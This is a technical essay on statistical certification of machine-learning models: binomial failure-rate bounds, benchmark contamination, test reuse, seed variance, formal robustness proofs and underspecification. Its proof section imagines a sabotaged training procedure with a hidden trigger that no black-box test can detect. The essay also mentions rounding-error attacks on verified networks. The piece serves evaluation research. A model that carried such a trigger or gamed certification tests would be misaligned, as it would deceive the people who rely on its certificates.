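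A zero-failure test often rejects good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 inputs without a failure. A developer could instead plan to test about 4,750 inputs and allow one failure, and passing that test would also demonstrate a failure rate below 0.1%. But the developer has to choose this plan before testing begins. If the developer tests 3,000 inputs and extends the test to 4,750 only after seeing one failure, a model that fails at a rate of 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

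Many evaluations report the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors. With no failures the standard error is zero, so the interval for the failure rate contains only zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Wilson's interval (a better approximation) or a Bayesian one to the exact method, which tends to give wider intervals than necessary. For a certificate, the exact method seems the better choice. After 3,000 failure-free inputs, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.090%, but a model that fails slightly more often than this would pass the test 6.7% of the time, which is more than δ allows. The Bayesian bound with a flat prior is 0.10%, the same as the exact bound.

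A bound on the failure rate computed from tests pooled across several models may not hold for each model. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that turns plain descriptions into a formal engineering language. The system succeeded in all 604 cases, which gives a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper rightly limits this bound to similar prompts, but the cases pool four different language models, so the bound applies to a random choice among the four. If each model had a quarter of the cases, the bound for any one of them would be about 2%.

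### How a held-out test goes wrong

Langford describes the test as a game between a developer and a sceptical verifier. The developer must commit to a model before the verifier draws the test examples.

Developers of language models often break this rule by accident, because they train on internet text and many tests are public online. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether four public base models would write out test questions that did not appear in their input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so only about seven remain uncontaminated for ERNIE, and a perfect score on seven problems shows only that the failure rate is below 35%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier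 model it tested could reproduce the official bug fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks in that benchmark.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed 74 models whose fine-tuning data contained a known amount of contamination. They estimated that leaked test items raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while a control model trained only on legitimate data showed no gain. Among 47 public models, contamination was fairly uniform and so rarely changed the rankings. It therefore matters less for choosing between models than for a certificate, which states an absolute failure rate that contamination can make look too low.

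Keeping the test secret helps prevent inflated scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends private questions or answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers cannot access. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a private test set removes only one cause of inflated scores. For example, an AI agent that can search the web may find the answers during the test.

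A secret test set also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using its results to adjust the model. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 3,000 inputs, which gives a bound of 0.35%. The developer patches those five cases and reruns the same test with no failures. The formula now gives 0.10%, although the model has hardly improved on anything else. Real adjustments are usually less direct, but each score still influences the next change.

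*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates how many test inputs are needed to avoid the problem. Its formula requires about 18,400 inputs to measure one model's failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 33,400 for 20 models that are all fixed before the test. If the developer adjusts each model after seeing the previous score, this calculation is no longer valid, and using a fresh test set each time takes about 668,000 inputs in total. Other methods need fewer inputs. For example, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm that limits how much each answer reveals about the test set. Picking the best of several runs on one test set is a milder case of the same problem.

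The inputs must also be independent, and test questions often come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, and allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, so the test was worth only about 1,000 independent questions. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual formula for this factor, the design effect:

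1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, so a factor of nine corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5.

If there are no failures, every score is the same, so the data provide no estimate of ρ. Counting each group as one trial is then the safe choice. A perfect score on DROP would give a bound of 3/588, or 0.5%, instead of the 0.03% that 9,622 independent questions would give.

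The last condition, often the hardest to satisfy, is that the test inputs come from the distribution of inputs the model will receive in use. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A certificate requires accuracy on the wider population, but hardly any benchmarks are random samples from a defined population. Their questions are usually the ones their makers managed to write or collect. Even a random sample of last year's user requests may not resemble next year's requests.

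A small mismatch between the distribution of test inputs and the distribution of inputs in use can account for most of the bound on the failure rate in use. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate on the test distribution by up to Λ. If Λ is 1%, a bound of 0.1% on the test distribution becomes a bound of 1.1% in use, and testing more inputs from the test distribution would not reduce the added 1%.

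### Models that sample their answers

When a model generates its answers at random, each trial draws both a prompt and an answer. If the tester takes one answer to each fresh prompt, the trials still fail independently, each with probability R(f). The binomial bound therefore holds unchanged, and its δ accounts for the randomness in both the prompts and the answers.

Suppose a tester collects ten answers to each of 300 prompts and finds no failures. If every prompt has the same failure probability, the 3,000 answers give as much evidence as single answers to 3,000 prompts, and the bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If instead a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, nine of the ten answers to each prompt are redundant, and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot distinguish these cases, so the certified bound has to be 1%.

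More generally, Miller advises averaging the answers to each prompt and treating the averages as the data. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / n

where p is the failure probability of a prompt. The first term is the data variance from Wang's split, which repeated answers leave unchanged. In Miller's example, where p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. For a fixed total number of answers, one answer per prompt gives the smallest variance. Repetition makes sense when good prompts are scarce, or when the behaviour on a particular prompt matters in itself.

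Whether a language model refuses a harmful request often depends on the randomness in sampling its answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small language models and sampled 20 answers per request from each, using four temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of words is) and five sampling seeds, which are unrelated to training seeds. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests drew both refusals and answers that complied at least in part. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5–12% of verdicts changed. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the language model that judged the answers.

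Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is not enough to assess safety. This is right if the aim is to label individual prompts as safe or unsafe, since for one model a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. But the conclusion is too strong for estimating R(f), because mismatches in both directions are part of the rate that the test measures. The bound does need adjusting for errors by the judge. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures, a bound of 0.1% on reported failures becomes a bound of 0.125% on actual failures.

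Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeats each prompt many times to estimate how often failures occur under sustained use. Models that scored similarly on a few answers per prompt had substantially different failure rates. Broadwater treats the answers to a prompt as independent trials, but warns that shared server conditions could correlate them and make the error bars too narrow.

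A certificate should also state whether a user can try again, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. The certificate should also fix the temperature. Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier results, but Miller shows that this can change the average score as well as the noise. In one of Miller's examples, average accuracy rises from 2/3 to 3/4 because the model always gives its more probable answer. A certificate based on such tests would not describe the system people will use.

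### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification replaces the sample of inputs with a mathematical proof. The most common property is *local robustness*, which *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) defines as follows. A model F is robust at an input x, within a distance r, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

For an image classifier, this could mean that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% never changes the label. The statement is about one network with fixed weights and has no δ.

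We can illustrate such a proof with a tiny network, f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x), by showing that its output never exceeds 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 1, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. We therefore split the region at x = 0.5. In the lower half, the first term is zero, so the output is at most 0. In the upper half, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. The true maximum is 0, so the bounds this method gives can be loose, and failing to find a proof does not mean that the property is false.

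Real verifiers combine such bounds with searches over many cases. The number of cases can double with every unit in the network, so exact verification soon becomes impractical. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) note in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* that methods for proving robustness across the whole input space work only for networks with up to a few hundred parameters. Checking the neighbourhood of a single input is much easier, and they did this for thousands of images on a network with 1.7 million parameters.

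Local robustness cannot hold at every input, because any classifier that uses more than one label has inputs next to a boundary between labels. Global versions therefore let the model decline to answer near a boundary, or cover only its confident predictions. Robustness also doesn't imply correctness, since a network that keeps labeling a stop sign as a speed limit under every small change is robust at that input. Proofs that assume exact arithmetic can also fail in practice. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can use rounding errors to fool a network that a verifier has passed.

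### Between testing and proof

*Randomised smoothing* gives a robustness guarantee for networks that are too large to verify. It builds a new classifier g, whose answer for x is the label that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the winning label has probability at least q, with q above one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

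σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the distance is 0.64.

The geometric part is a proof and covers every input within that distance. But nobody can calculate q exactly for a large network, so the tester samples noise and uses the binomial bound. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, q is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is 1.9. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky noise sample produces a false certificate for this input. A tester who certifies 1,000 inputs this way should expect up to one false certificate. The guarantee applies to g, so the developer has to deploy g. Each answer then takes many evaluations of f and is itself subject to sampling error.

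*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) relaxes the deterministic guarantee by requiring the output to be safe for all but a share ε of random disturbances to the input. Any ε above zero allows some disturbances that make the output unsafe, and setting ε to zero restores the deterministic guarantee.

Blohm and colleagues run a local check on each input in a large sample from the whole input distribution. For each input, they measure the model's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If no confident prediction in the sample has a distance below ρ, they conclude that such predictions are rare across the distribution. In their main setting, they make up at most 1% of confident predictions, provided that at least 1% of all predictions are that confident. This bound holds with 99% confidence over the draw of the sample.

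The method needed 989,534 inputs. A zero-failure test of the same joint event, with one distance and one confidence level fixed in advance, would need about 46,000. The extra inputs make the guarantee hold for all distances and all sufficiently common confidence levels at once, so the tester can choose the distance and confidence level after seeing the data.

How much the result can be trusted depends on the local check. Some experiments used an attack that searches for a nearby input with a different label. An attack can miss the nearest such input and so overstate its distance, and the certificate then means only that this attack rarely succeeds. Of 230 experiments on 40 networks, 211 were consistent with the guarantee on separate test data. Blohm and colleagues suspect that distribution shift explains many of the other 19, because they simulated new inputs by adding noise to existing images.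 Their theorem shows that a total variation distance of only 0.1% between the sampled and real distributions raises the 1% limit to 12%.

| Method | Inputs covered | What the error probability refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | the tested distribution, on average | the draw of the test set (and of the answers) |
| Formal verification | every input in a region | none |
| Randomised smoothing | every input within a distance of x | the draw of noise around x |
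| Sampled global robustness | all but a small share of confident predictions | the draw of the sample of inputs |

### Other inputs and the next run

A model with a low average failure rate can still fail every time on certain rare inputs. Suppose a phrase that occurs in one input in a million always makes a model misbehave. A test of 3,000 inputs has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The model can pass, and the resulting bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate can be true, but the bound offers no protection against an attacker who knows the phrase. A proof covers every input in its region, however rare, but none outside it. A network that provably withstands a 1% change in brightness may fail at 2%, or when someone rotates the image.

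None of this evidence carries over to the next training run. Retraining gives a new function that needs its own test or proof, and certified robustness can also vary from seed to seed. The certified checkpoint is only one sample of what the training procedure produces. Even if the test had left no doubt that this model is good, the exact binomial bound for one success in one trial would still allow up to 95% of the procedure's runs to be bad, at 95% confidence.

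## Judging a training procedure by training it again

A single good run is weak evidence that the training procedure is good, so a developer can train again to learn more. Retraining on the same data with a new seed takes only computing time, and it shows how much the result depended on the programmed randomness. Retraining on a new data set of the same size also shows how much the result depended on the sample, but data are often scarcer than computing time. R(A) averages over both seeds and data sets, so a developer cannot measure it by changing only the seed.

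### Counting good runs

Suppose a developer decides in advance what counts as a bad run, say a model failure rate above 0.1%, and then trains r times on the same data with random seeds. Every run has the same unknown chance s of being bad, so the binomial bound for a held-out test applies with runs in place of inputs. If all r runs are good, then with confidence 1 − δ

s ≤ 1 − δ^(1/r)

| Runs, all good | Share of bad runs still possible at 95% confidence |
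|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten good runs out of ten are therefore compatible with a procedure in which a quarter of all runs are bad. If one of the ten is bad, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of bad runs rises to 39%. Ruling out a 5% share at the same confidence level takes 59 runs, all of them good, which is practical for a small classifier but far too expensive for a large language model.

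The developer's verdict on each run may also be wrong. After a test of 3,000 inputs with no failures, each verdict holds with 95% confidence, but a few of the 59 could be false. For 95% confidence in all 59 at once, the developer can use δ = 0.05/59 for each, which takes about 7,100 inputs with no failures, and can reuse the same inputs for every run. The total chance of error is then up to 10%, with up to 5% from the draw of the inputs and up to 5% from the draw of the seeds.

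A developer needs fewer runs if they assume a shape for the distribution. If R(f) follows a normal distribution across seeds, ten runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of runs are worse than the average of the ten plus 2.9 times their standard deviation. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. If a fifth of a procedure's runs collapse completely and the rest are perfect, there is an 11% chance that ten runs will all be perfect, and the formula would then put the limit at zero failures.

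### What new data would cost

Even 299 good runs on one data set don't show that runs on another would have been good. This matters to a developer who keeps retraining on fresh data, as the maker of the junk-mail filter does.

Luo and Barber ask what N examples can show about R(A) when the procedure trains on n of them at a time. In a *black-box test*, the developer may run the procedure any finite number of times, with any seeds, on subsamples of the data or on invented data. The developer may choose each data set based on earlier results and examine every trained model. The only other restriction is that the developer cannot read the training code. The test either certifies that R(A) is below a limit τ or does not. Luo and Barber require the chance of a false certificate to be at most δ for every procedure and every data distribution. The *power* of the test is its chance of certifying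 a procedure whose R(A) is below τ.

Apart from a small correction to τ that vanishes as N grows, their main theorem is

power ≤ δ × (1 + (τ − R(A)) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n)

where R_max is the failure rate of the worst possible model, usually close to 1. In their example, the right answer is yes or no with equal frequency, the limit is τ = 0.5, and there is one example more than the procedure needs for training, so N = n + 1. The power is then at most about 2δ (Luo and Barber write α for δ). With δ = 0.05, even a procedure that always returns a perfect model has at most a 10% chance of a certificate saying that it beats a coin toss. Ignoring the data and issuing certificates at random 5% of the time would do half as well.

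The power is even lower at the limits that interest a certifier. If τ is 0.001 instead of 0.5, the power for a perfect procedure is at most 5.005%, which is practically the same as issuing certificates at random.

We can derive the bound for a perfect procedure A in a few lines. Imagine a sabotaged version A′ that works exactly like A unless the training data contain one particular trigger example, in which case it returns a model that always fails. Let the trigger be just common enough to turn up in a training set of n examples with probability τ. Then R(A′) is at least τ, so the test may certify A′ with probability at most δ. The N available examples all miss the trigger with probability (1 − τ)^(N/n). When they do, the developer cannot tell A′ from A, because there are infinitely many possible examples and no finite number of experiments with invented data is likely to hit on the right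 one. The test therefore certifies A′ at least as often as (1 − τ)^(N/n) times its power for A. This product can't exceed δ, which gives

power ≤ δ / (1 − τ)^(N/n)

With n = 10,000 and τ = 0.001, the trigger needs to make up only one example in ten million.

A simple test comes close to the limit. It divides the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains a model on n examples from each batch, and tests that model on the remaining one. Each batch is an independent trial that fails with probability R(A), so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. By Luo and Barber's theorem, no other method, including cross-validation and resampling, can do much better, even though this one tests each model on only a single input.

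Showing that R(A) is below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 batches without a failure, which is about 30 million examples if the procedure trains on 10,000 at a time. Training one model and showing the same thing about R(f) takes about 13,000. The developer could use fewer examples by shrinking n, but the certificate would then describe a procedure that trains on less data and probably produces worse models.

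Luo and Barber prove a similar limit for tests of whether one algorithm beats another, so without further assumptions, a single data set cannot reliably establish that a new training procedure is better than an old one. If the loss from a failure has no upper bound, no black-box test does better than chance with any amount of data.

Most real training procedures probably don't contain triggers, and a developer may have good reasons to think theirs doesn't. In that case, the confidence in R(A) comes from those reasons and not from the test, so a certificate should state them.

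### Why stability helps so little

An assumption of stability does not exclude the sabotaged procedure, even though a single example can drastically change the model it produces. Dropping a given example from the training data matters only if that example is the trigger, so β, the chance that dropping one example changes the outcome on a fresh input, is only about τ/n.

Luo and Barber prove that their limit on power stays the same if the test has to be valid only for procedures with β up to some threshold, as long as that threshold is at least 2/n. With 10,000 training examples, the limit is therefore unchanged even if the test has to be valid only for procedures where dropping one example changes at most one outcome in 5,000.

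If β is far below 1/n, however, the bound of 2nβ on the average gap between R(f) and R(A) is close to zero, so testing a single model is enough to estimate both. Stability thus makes R(A) easy to estimate only where R(A) and R(f) are almost equal. It is an open question whether some other mild assumption would do better.

### What cross-validation estimates

Developers usually use K-fold cross-validation rather than splitting their data into thousands of batches. They divide the data into K parts and train K models, each without one of the parts, then test each model on the part it didn't train on. They average the K results, train a final model on all the data, and deploy that one. The K tests don't include the final model, so their average is not a direct measurement of its failure rate, though it is easy to read it as one.

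Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that this is a mistake for linear regression by least squares. If the noise in the data is normal with constant variance, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the final model's true error for any given set of training inputs. The true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, while the estimate depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted values), and by a classical result the coefficients and residuals are independent. So if a colleague measured new outcomes for the same inputs, cross-validation on the colleague's data would be just as informative about our model as cross-validation on our own. This explains why the estimate and the true error were almost unrelated in the simulation by Cai and colleagues.

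The cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error over training sets than to the model's own error, and so is closer to R(A) for slightly smaller training sets. Bates and colleagues show that the same holds for bootstrap estimates, and for a single split if the developer retrains on all the data afterwards. These proofs cover only least squares. In simulations of logistic regression, the correlation with the model's own error was larger than for least squares but still small. With regularisation, cross-validation estimates were weakly correlated with that error. When examples greatly outnumber parameters, the model's own error is close to the average because all training sets lead to nearly the same model.

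Cross-validation intervals can also be too narrow. The standard formula treats the errors on all examples as independent, but each example is also used to train models that are tested on other examples. With 90 observations and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To achieve the intended rate, the intervals would have had to be 1.6 times as wide. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single round of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues propose a nested version, which runs cross-validation inside cross-validation to measure the variance that the standard formula leaves out. It reduced the miss rate to about 13% in the same setting, but required about 1,000 times as many model fits.

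Recent work mostly agrees. In simulations with random forests and neural networks, *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) again found that intervals that ignored the correlation between folds contained the true value too rarely. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive an exact formula for the variance of the estimate, whose target is again the average over training samples. Their formula holds the seeds fixed or averages over them, so a developer who uses it for a neural network must account separately for variation between seeds. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) constructs confidence sets for a third target, the average risk of the K fitted models, none of which is the final model.

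It is still possible to estimate one model's error without a separate test set. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, do so for logistic regression with many predictors. They correct the fitted model's scores without refitting, and prove that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples if the predictors are normally distributed (and in some other cases). They also prove that a popular bootstrap correction can stay biased even with unlimited resamples, and that intervals based on it can miss the true error almost every time. But such methods require a proof for each type of model, and nothing comparable exists here for a large neural network.

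Another possibility is to combine the two kinds of evidence. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, start from one model's own held-out test and improve it with the results of models trained on other splits of the data:

estimate = w × (own test result) + (1 − w) × (average over splits), with w = V / (V + σ²)

V is the variance of the true error across models, and σ² is the sampling variance of the model's own test. If the models hardly differ, the estimate gives most of the weight to the average. In a test on bicycle rentals, with 80 training and 220 test examples, this kind of estimate had a typical error of about 1,930, compared with 2,050 for the model's own test and 2,040 for cross-validation.

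The method can make a certificate miss bad models. Suppose a model fails on 8% of its test inputs with a standard error of 1 point, while the average over splits is 5% and the models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The weight w is then 0.2, and the estimate is 5.6%. This estimate is sensible if failure rates are normally distributed, as Pan and colleagues assume. But if most runs are fine and a few are terrible, the method lowers the reported failure rates of the terrible models.

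### How much do runs really differ?

The variation between seeds is easier to study, because anyone with enough computing time can run as many seeds as they like. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes with 10,000 test images. The study compared four training lengths, with 60,000 runs of each. The longest, 64 passes through the data, gave an average test accuracy of 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best of these runs beat the worst by 1.4 points, and the best seeds made over 10% fewer errors than the average.

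Jordan then divided the test images into two halves to check whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, as they should if some runs are really better. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Someone who kept retraining until the test score looked good would have gained almost nothing.

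This is because the errors in a run are almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. A run is like a toss of 10,000 coins, one for each image, each with its own bias. Some runs get more images right by luck, but that doesn't make them more likely to do better on another 10,000 images.

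With θ(x) for the share of runs that fail on input x, independent errors on m test inputs would give the test score a variance of Σ θ(x)(1 − θ(x)) / m². Any variance beyond this comes from real differences in R(f), and Jordan proves that the following estimate is unbiased:

variance of R(f) = m/(m − 1) × (variance of test scores − Σ θ(x)(1 − θ(x)) / m²)

The coin tosses alone account for a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the observed 0.149. This leaves R(f) with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The rows in the table of runs and inputs have nearly equal averages, although their 1s are in different columns.

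No particular source of randomness accounts for the differences in where runs fail. In a separate experiment with 128 passes, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images. When Jordan used the same seed for both runs but multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 in one of them, they disagreed on 5.14%. Fixing the seed therefore does little to preserve which inputs a model fails on if anything else about the run changes.

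These results support using R(A), averaged over seeds, as a guide to one model. They also show that bad runs can be very rare. None of the 60,000 long runs scored below 93%, so with 95% confidence at most 0.005% of all such runs would. But nearly equal accuracy gives little assurance about rare and serious failures, because the average error here was 5.6% and small differences are hard to detect within it. If one type of failure affects 0.01% of inputs in one run and 0.03% in another, it is three times as common in the second, yet the difference of 0.02 points is smaller than Jordan's 0.033 and would not be noticeable.

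*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents trained to act on small maps, separates these effects with a model from the theory of educational testing. With r runs, m inputs and k repeated trials of each run on each input, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(seed)/r + σ²(input)/m + σ²(seed × input)/(rm) + σ²(noise)/(rmk)

The third component arises when some inputs are easier for one run than for others. In these terms, Jordan found a large seed × input component and a tiny seed component. More test inputs reduce every term except the first, and more runs reduce every term except the second, so neither can replace the other. If all runs are tested on the same inputs, the second term cancels in a comparison of procedures but not in a claim about new inputs.

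### When runs differ in quality

Jordan also found that the seed component is large when training is short or when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is too high. After 4 passes instead of 64, R(f) had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, and runs that did better than average on one half of the test images also did better on the other. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the variance of R(f) fivefold, but the standard deviation of the test score rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, so a developer who looked only at the spread of test scores would have missed the increase in the seed component.

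The clearest exception involves BERT, a language model from 2018. Jordan fine-tuned its two sizes, BERT-base and BERT-large, 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation of the true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large, a hundredfold difference in variance. Choosing the run with the best validation score barely helps for BERT-base, where the top 15% of runs gained only 0.09 points on new data, but for BERT-large it finds models that really are better. The two procedures have almost the same description, so only repeated runs could have revealed the difference.

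Newer studies have found more such cases. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored each model on ten separate samples of its pictures. The standard deviation between training runs was 3.2 times as large as that between samples from the same model. Drawing more pictures would reduce only the variation between samples. Still, the score varied between runs by only 1.3% of its average.

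*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of a language model with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Independent errors produce a variance no larger than the ordinary sampling variance R(A)(1 − R(A))/m, so a larger spread means that some runs are better than others. Developers can quickly check for this without estimating θ(x), although the spread itself is uncertain with only a few runs. A small spread is less conclusive because noise may mask real differences between runs, as it did with the high learning rate.

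How much runs differ also depends on what one measures and on which inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a gap of 83 percentage points in certified robustness between the best and worst of ten seeds. The variance Jordan measured was larger on shifted images, and *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a more extreme case in speech recognition, where six seeds had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on familiar recordings and up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection.

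## Equal test scores, different failures when the inputs change

The six speech-recognition runs looked interchangeable only on familiar recordings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in image recognition, medicine and language processing. They traced it to *underspecified* training procedures, which can return many models with equally good held-out scores that behave differently on other inputs. In the table of runs and inputs, these models' rows have equal averages, but the averages can differ once a shift in the inputs changes the weights on the columns.

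Other failures under shift are *structural failures*, in which a model fits the training data better by learning the wrong behaviour, so every good run goes wrong in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous, so the ink helped to predict the diagnosis, and a model that ignored it would have had a worse held-out score. In practice, the network would be used on lesions that nobody had marked yet. Retraining it with a new seed would not fix the problem, because the new model would also rely on ink.

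When a procedure is underspecified, some of the models it could return may already behave as intended, with held-out scores as good as the rest. The held-out test cannot identify these models, so the developer gets one only by luck. A certifier who finds a structural failure in one checkpoint will probably find it in the next run's checkpoint too, but a failure due to underspecification may not recur. If one checkpoint lacks such a failure, the next may still have it.

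### Why the data leave the choice open

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is the forecast of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. If β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious, the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

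dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

The early case numbers therefore grow exponentially, and they determine only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. An infectious period of 20 days with β = 0.25 fits this growth, but so does an infectious period of half a day with β = 2.2. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

This is 48% for the disease that lasts 20 days and 0.4% for the one that lasts half a day.

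D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to its early part by gradient descent. The pair they got depended on the starting value of D, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, even though the equations were correct and the data were clean. All of the fits would have passed a held-out test on other days from the same early period. Epidemiologists solve this problem with outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

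Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, which means many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the first layer of weights is random and only the second layer learns. In the limit where the numbers of neurons, examples and input dimensions all grow in proportion, two such networks with independently drawn first layers have the same held-out error, but their predictions differ almost as much as is possible at that error.

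For any one of these networks, adding a particular small displacement to every input roughly triples the error. The same displacement hardly affects a network with a different first layer, so the procedure's average error is almost unchanged. A certificate for the procedure could therefore remain true under this shift even if the deployed model's error tripled.

However, the displacement has to be designed for a particular network, unlike the shift caused by a new camera or a new hospital. The result shows that equally good models can have different weaknesses, but finding out how often an ordinary shift exposes them requires experiments.

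### Retraining to look for differences

D'Amour and colleagues used the same protocol in all their case studies of deep learning:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only details that should not matter, such as the seed.
2. Confirm that all the models have nearly the same held-out score.
3. Run every model on stress tests that reflect what the application requires.
4. Check whether the differences on the stress tests are large, whether the held-out scores predict them, and whether they are systematic.

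A stress test can compare groups within the usual test set, use data from a changed distribution, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The size of a difference between models' stress results is most informative when compared with something else, such as the spread of their held-out scores or the gap between two competing architectures. If the held-out scores predict the stress results, the models weren't equivalent, and the developer could pick the one with the best held-out score. The differences also have to be larger than chance would produce with a limited number of test inputs.

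For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, 30 times from the same checkpoint. They stress-tested both networks on artificially corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

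| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models had a mean held-out accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 runs would be about 11 points apart. Sampling noise would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points if errors on the 50,000 test images were independent, so it cannot explain the spread. The held-out scores were also poor predictors of which models would do well on corrupted images, since every 95% interval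 for the correlation included zero.

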